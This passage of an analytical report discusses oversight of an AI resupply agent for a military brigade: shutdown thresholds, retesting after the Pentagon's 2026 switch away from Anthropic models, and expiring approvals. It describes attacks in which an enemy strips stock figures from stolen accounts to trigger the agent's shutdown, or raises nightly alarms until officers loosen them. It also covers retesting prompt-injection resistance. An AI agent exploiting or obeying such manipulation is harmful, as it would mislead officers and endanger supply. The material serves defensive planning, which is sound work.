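The brigade can work out how easy that would be. Its 12 units send 168 reports a week, and normally 10% of these lack stock figures. Suppose the enemy controls some accounts and removes the stock figures from every report they send. The weekly stability index rises to about 0.05 with one account, 0.16 with two and 0.33 with three, which is well past the usual upper cut-off of 0.25. Automatic shutdown at 0.25 would therefore let an enemy with three stolen accounts shut the agent down.

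A better response is to recalculate the index without each group of suspicious units. If leaving out three units returns it to normal, staff can plan for those three by hand and let the agent serve the other nine. They should radio the three units before rejecting their reports, because units under attack may also have no time to measure their stocks and may need supplies most.

An enemy could also trigger an alarm every night until the officers stop responding or raise the threshold, and then send a false fuel request. Nobody on the night shift should be able to loosen an alarm permanently. Automatic shutdown makes more sense for faults that an outsider cannot easily imitate, such as a model file that no longer matches the approved one.

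### Keeping the ability to work by hand

All these plans assume that staff can still write a convoy order. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who tells staff not to bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official reasonably wants them to learn a new skill, and staff can follow the rule while doing the work themselves first. But if everyone starts with the agent's draft, new officers may never learn to plan without it.

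Even skilled people who have been monitoring a system need time to work out what it was doing before they can take over. Richard and colleagues review studies of people who supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once. In these studies, the time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and was often more important than experience. A drill should therefore begin halfway through a shift, with some convoys on the road and half the drafts unfinished. An hourly printout of released orders and current stocks would make the handover faster.

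If staff wrote 20 orders by hand once a month, the practice would take about 20 extra hours. It would also produce 240 orders a year for estimating the staff's error rate, which the commander needs to compare the staff fairly with the agent.

### Replacing the model

Diagnosis assumes that most of the system has stayed the same. When the underlying model changes, the brigade may still have the same tools, instructions and notes file, but every decision comes from the new model.

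The Pentagon had to replace models on a large scale in 2026. On 27 February, Hegseth set a six-month deadline to phase out Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the replacement took place during a war.

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. All of the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes a slower process. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against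 Iran. The accounts are compatible if the late use was outside Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay indicated that such models are "not just plug and play".

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both". This feedback is useful to a commander, but it doesn't measure how often the new models make harmful errors.

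The replacement also affects contractors. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, which allows it to bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work. If barred, a contractor that had built the resupply agent on Claude would have to rebuild it on another model. The brigade might also lose any model judge that ran on Claude, and its frozen copy when it needed one for comparison.

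On 1 May the Pentagon expanded its pool of suppliers for classified networks to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Michael argued that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). Some contracts were not yet final, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) found it unclear whether all eight companies already had full authorisation to operate on those networks. The eight suppliers don't provide eight interchangeable models, since Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies.

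Depending on one model is dangerous. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two models can all fail together for the same reason. But a second supplier is useful in an emergency only if the brigade has already tested its agent on that supplier's model. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match the larger number of suppliers.

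### Which test results survive

After a model swap, the brigade can still use most of its test material, but many of its earlier results are no longer useful.

| Evidence | After a model swap |
|---|---|
| Stored reports, mission scenarios and attack cases | Reuse them for new runs |
| Results for staff working without the agent | Keep |
| Limits that ordinary software enforces | Keep after a short check, if nobody has changed the software |
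| The count of runs without a harmful error | Start again |
| The share of errors the officer catches | Measure again, since a new model makes different mistakes |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Test again, with some attacks designed for the new model |
| Baseline for unit reports | Keep |
| Baselines for tool calls and officer's corrections | Rebuild |

Some evidence still holds after a model change. For example, if the software takes every destination from a register the agent cannot edit, the limit on where convoys can go doesn't depend on the model. But a new model could write such fluent explanations that the officer checks fewer figures, so more errors might get through even if the agent is more accurate.

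Reviewing 598 new runs would take 15 officer shifts, and repeating the nine mission scenarios with an officer would take nine more. Three officers could finish in eight days if the new agent passed on the first attempt, and the red team could work at the same time. This schedule fits the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, but only if the brigade has kept its test material ready.

Comparing the new model's plans with the old model's can speed up the first check. Suppose both models plan from the same 400 stored reports, and their plans differ in quantities, routes or times in 100 cases. Officers who have already judged the old drafts need to review only those 100, which takes ten hours instead of 40. This is a good way to reject a poor replacement early, but the 598 runs are still needed because the developer may have seen the stored reports by then.

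The Pentagon's operational test manual requires test plans to identify the regression tests that follow retraining and to relate changes in a system's performance to earlier tests. But the manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't require anyone to repeat these tests when one language model replaces another.

A broader presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, makes assurance, which includes making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, however, it doesn't identify the office responsible or direct money to the work. They call "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for models that change constantly, but the brigade still needs a rule for when to test again.

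### Approvals that expire and changes agreed in advance

An approval can expire on a set date or after a stated event. The brigade's injection claim, for example, expires after 90 days, or sooner if someone changes the agent. The expiry date is useful because someone has to review the evidence on day 90 even if nobody has noticed that the notes file has grown or the officers have become careless.

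An expiry date is also arbitrary, because the agent could drift on day three or its approval could lapse in the middle of an attack. The commander should be able to extend the approval for a few days, with a written reason and tighter permissions. Without such a limit, repeated extensions would make the expiry date meaningless.

Expiry after an event is more precise, but the brigade has to know the event has happened. Richard and colleagues suggest a renewed approval process, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, when an agent's behaviour changes. They also suggest screening rules to decide which evidence remains valid after a declared update. If a supplier can replace a model without notice, the records and a slow alarm may both fail to reveal the change in time.

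The supplier's control over updates played a part in the Anthropic case. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the ruling. A brigade using a commercial model should have a contract that requires notice of updates and keeps the old version available until testing ends.

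The strongest objection to expiring approvals is that constant retesting holds back useful updates. A full retest takes 24 officer shifts, or 192 hours. Suppose an update cuts harmful errors from 0.4% to 0.3% of 40 daily orders. At 200 hours per error, it saves eight hours a day and makes up the testing time in 24 days. An update that cuts the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points saves 1.6 hours a day and takes 120 days to do so. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the brigade would sensibly skip most small improvements, including some that would have added up to a larger gain.

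The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI avoid this by submitting a predetermined change-control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

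Richard and colleagues mention such plans as a possible model for military agents. For the brigade, a plan could allow new road maps, a different order sheet, and minor updates to the same model. Each change would have to pass tests on the 400 stored reports and the 200 attacked cases, and the technicians would restore the old version if it failed. A new tool, a wider permission or a model from another company would still have to pass the full gate. If officers had to review only 100 changed drafts, the check would take ten hours, and even the update that saves 1.6 hours a day would save that much time within a week.

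This works best when the contractor knows what has changed. The maker of a device that reads X-rays can usually describe how it retrained its own model, but a contractor that rents a commercial language model may learn only that a new version is better. The FDA also doesn't have to assume that an enemy will study each update. Minor model updates should therefore qualify only if the supplier discloses enough about them, and the tests for each update should include some new attacked cases.

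Small changes can also add up. If the plan allowed each update to add 0.05 percentage points to the error rate, ten updates could add 0.5 points, as much as the brigade's entire limit. The technicians should compare every update with the version the commander originally approved rather than with the previous one. Even then, 400 reports are too few to detect such small increases, so the brigade would still need an expiry date, after which the updated agent has to pass the full test again.
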